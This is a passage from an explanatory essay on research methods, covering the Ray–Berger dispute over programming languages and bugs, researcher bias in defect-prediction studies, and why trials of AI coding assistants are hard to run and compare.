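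The original researchers disputed this account in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019* (Ray, Devanbu and Filkov, 2019), arguing that Berger's group had largely reproduced their results and reached the same cautious conclusion. They blamed most of the apparent conflict on the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 17 languages, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.003. When Berger and colleagues repeated the original analysis, PHP had a p-value of 0.009, which is significant at the first threshold but not the second.

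Ray and colleagues preferred a less strict method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Berger's group had also calculated it but did not base their conclusions on it. The choice depends on which error matters more. The Bonferroni correction makes even one false positive unlikely, but it misses more real differences. Neither method can show whether the labels were accurate, which is the more serious problem.

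The TypeScript result shows how much a labeling error can matter. The 2014 paper estimated that TypeScript had 35% fewer bug-fixing commits than average (p < 0.001). Ray's group soon discovered that the software they used to recognize languages had misidentified TypeScript files. The corrected version estimated 16% more bug-fixing commits than average, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ray and colleagues complained that Berger's group had compared results with the uncorrected version. Berger's group answered the complaints in *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* (2019).

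Studies of AI that use activity records depend on similar labels, but AI use is harder to identify than a programming language. File names usually show the language, while a developer who copies a function from a chatbot may leave no record that AI was used.

### Does it matter who does the study?

If different research groups consistently get different results, the groups' own methods may be part of the reason. Shepperd, Bowes and Hall (2014) tested this in *Researcher Bias* by analyzing 600 results from 42 studies of software that predicts which parts of a program contain bugs. The research group accounted for 31% of the variation in how well the predictions worked, while the choice of prediction algorithm accounted for only 1.3%.

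Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) challenged that interpretation. They pointed out that research groups tend to reuse the same datasets and measurements of code, so a difference between groups may be a difference between datasets. When they reduced this overlap, the research group mattered less than the type of measurement.

The same overlap makes it hard to judge how much researchers influenced the results of AI studies. Companies that sell coding assistants helped run most of the early trials that found speedups, while METR, which doesn't sell one, found the slowdown. But METR also chose experienced developers working on their own projects. If METR had timed freelancers on a web server, or if GitHub had recruited maintainers of large projects, one could begin to separate the researchers' influence from the effect of the study design.

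Independent groups could learn more by exchanging study designs than by criticizing each other's published results, which can take years. In the dispute over programming languages, the two sides still disagreed five years after the first paper about whether its result had been reproduced.

### What is new about AI

The older programming practices changed slowly enough for evidence to accumulate. Hannay and colleagues could combine experiments published between 1998 and 2007 because pair programming changed little over that period. Maier's meta-analysis of AI coding assistants covers a shorter period, but includes tools ranging from early autocomplete to Cursor.

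A single trial can now last long enough for AI tools to change substantially before it ends. Arisholm's sessions with pairs were spread over five months, and METR's first trial lasted about as long. If AI models' time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimated, they would grow to about 2.6 times their starting value in five months. An average over the whole trial could then be inaccurate for the tools at both the start and the end.

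Rapid change also makes results harder to check. Prechelt could correct the 28-to-1 ratio three decades later because the original researchers had published their raw data, and anyone who doubts Arisholm's findings can still repeat the experiment with new pairs of programmers. Others could reanalyze an AI trial in the same way if its data were published, but nobody could repeat the trial once the vendor had withdrawn the model.

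The other new difficulty is finding people to compare AI users with. Some developers refuse to work without AI, and apparent non-users may be using it privately. Researchers studying test-driven development had plenty of projects for comparison but few that used the method. Karac and Turhan cite a search of Java projects on GitHub that found only 0.8% following it.

Mislabeled groups distort studies of both test-driven development and AI assistants. If only 12% of the projects that claim to use test-driven development really follow it, comparing all of those projects with others will hide most of any effect. If half the developers in an AI study's control group privately use a chatbot that helps as much as the tool under test, the measured difference will be about half the true effect. Researchers can correct for this if they know how many people are in the wrong group. Fucci's team had software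 that recorded what each programmer did, but a log of one coding tool won't show questions typed into a chatbot on a phone.
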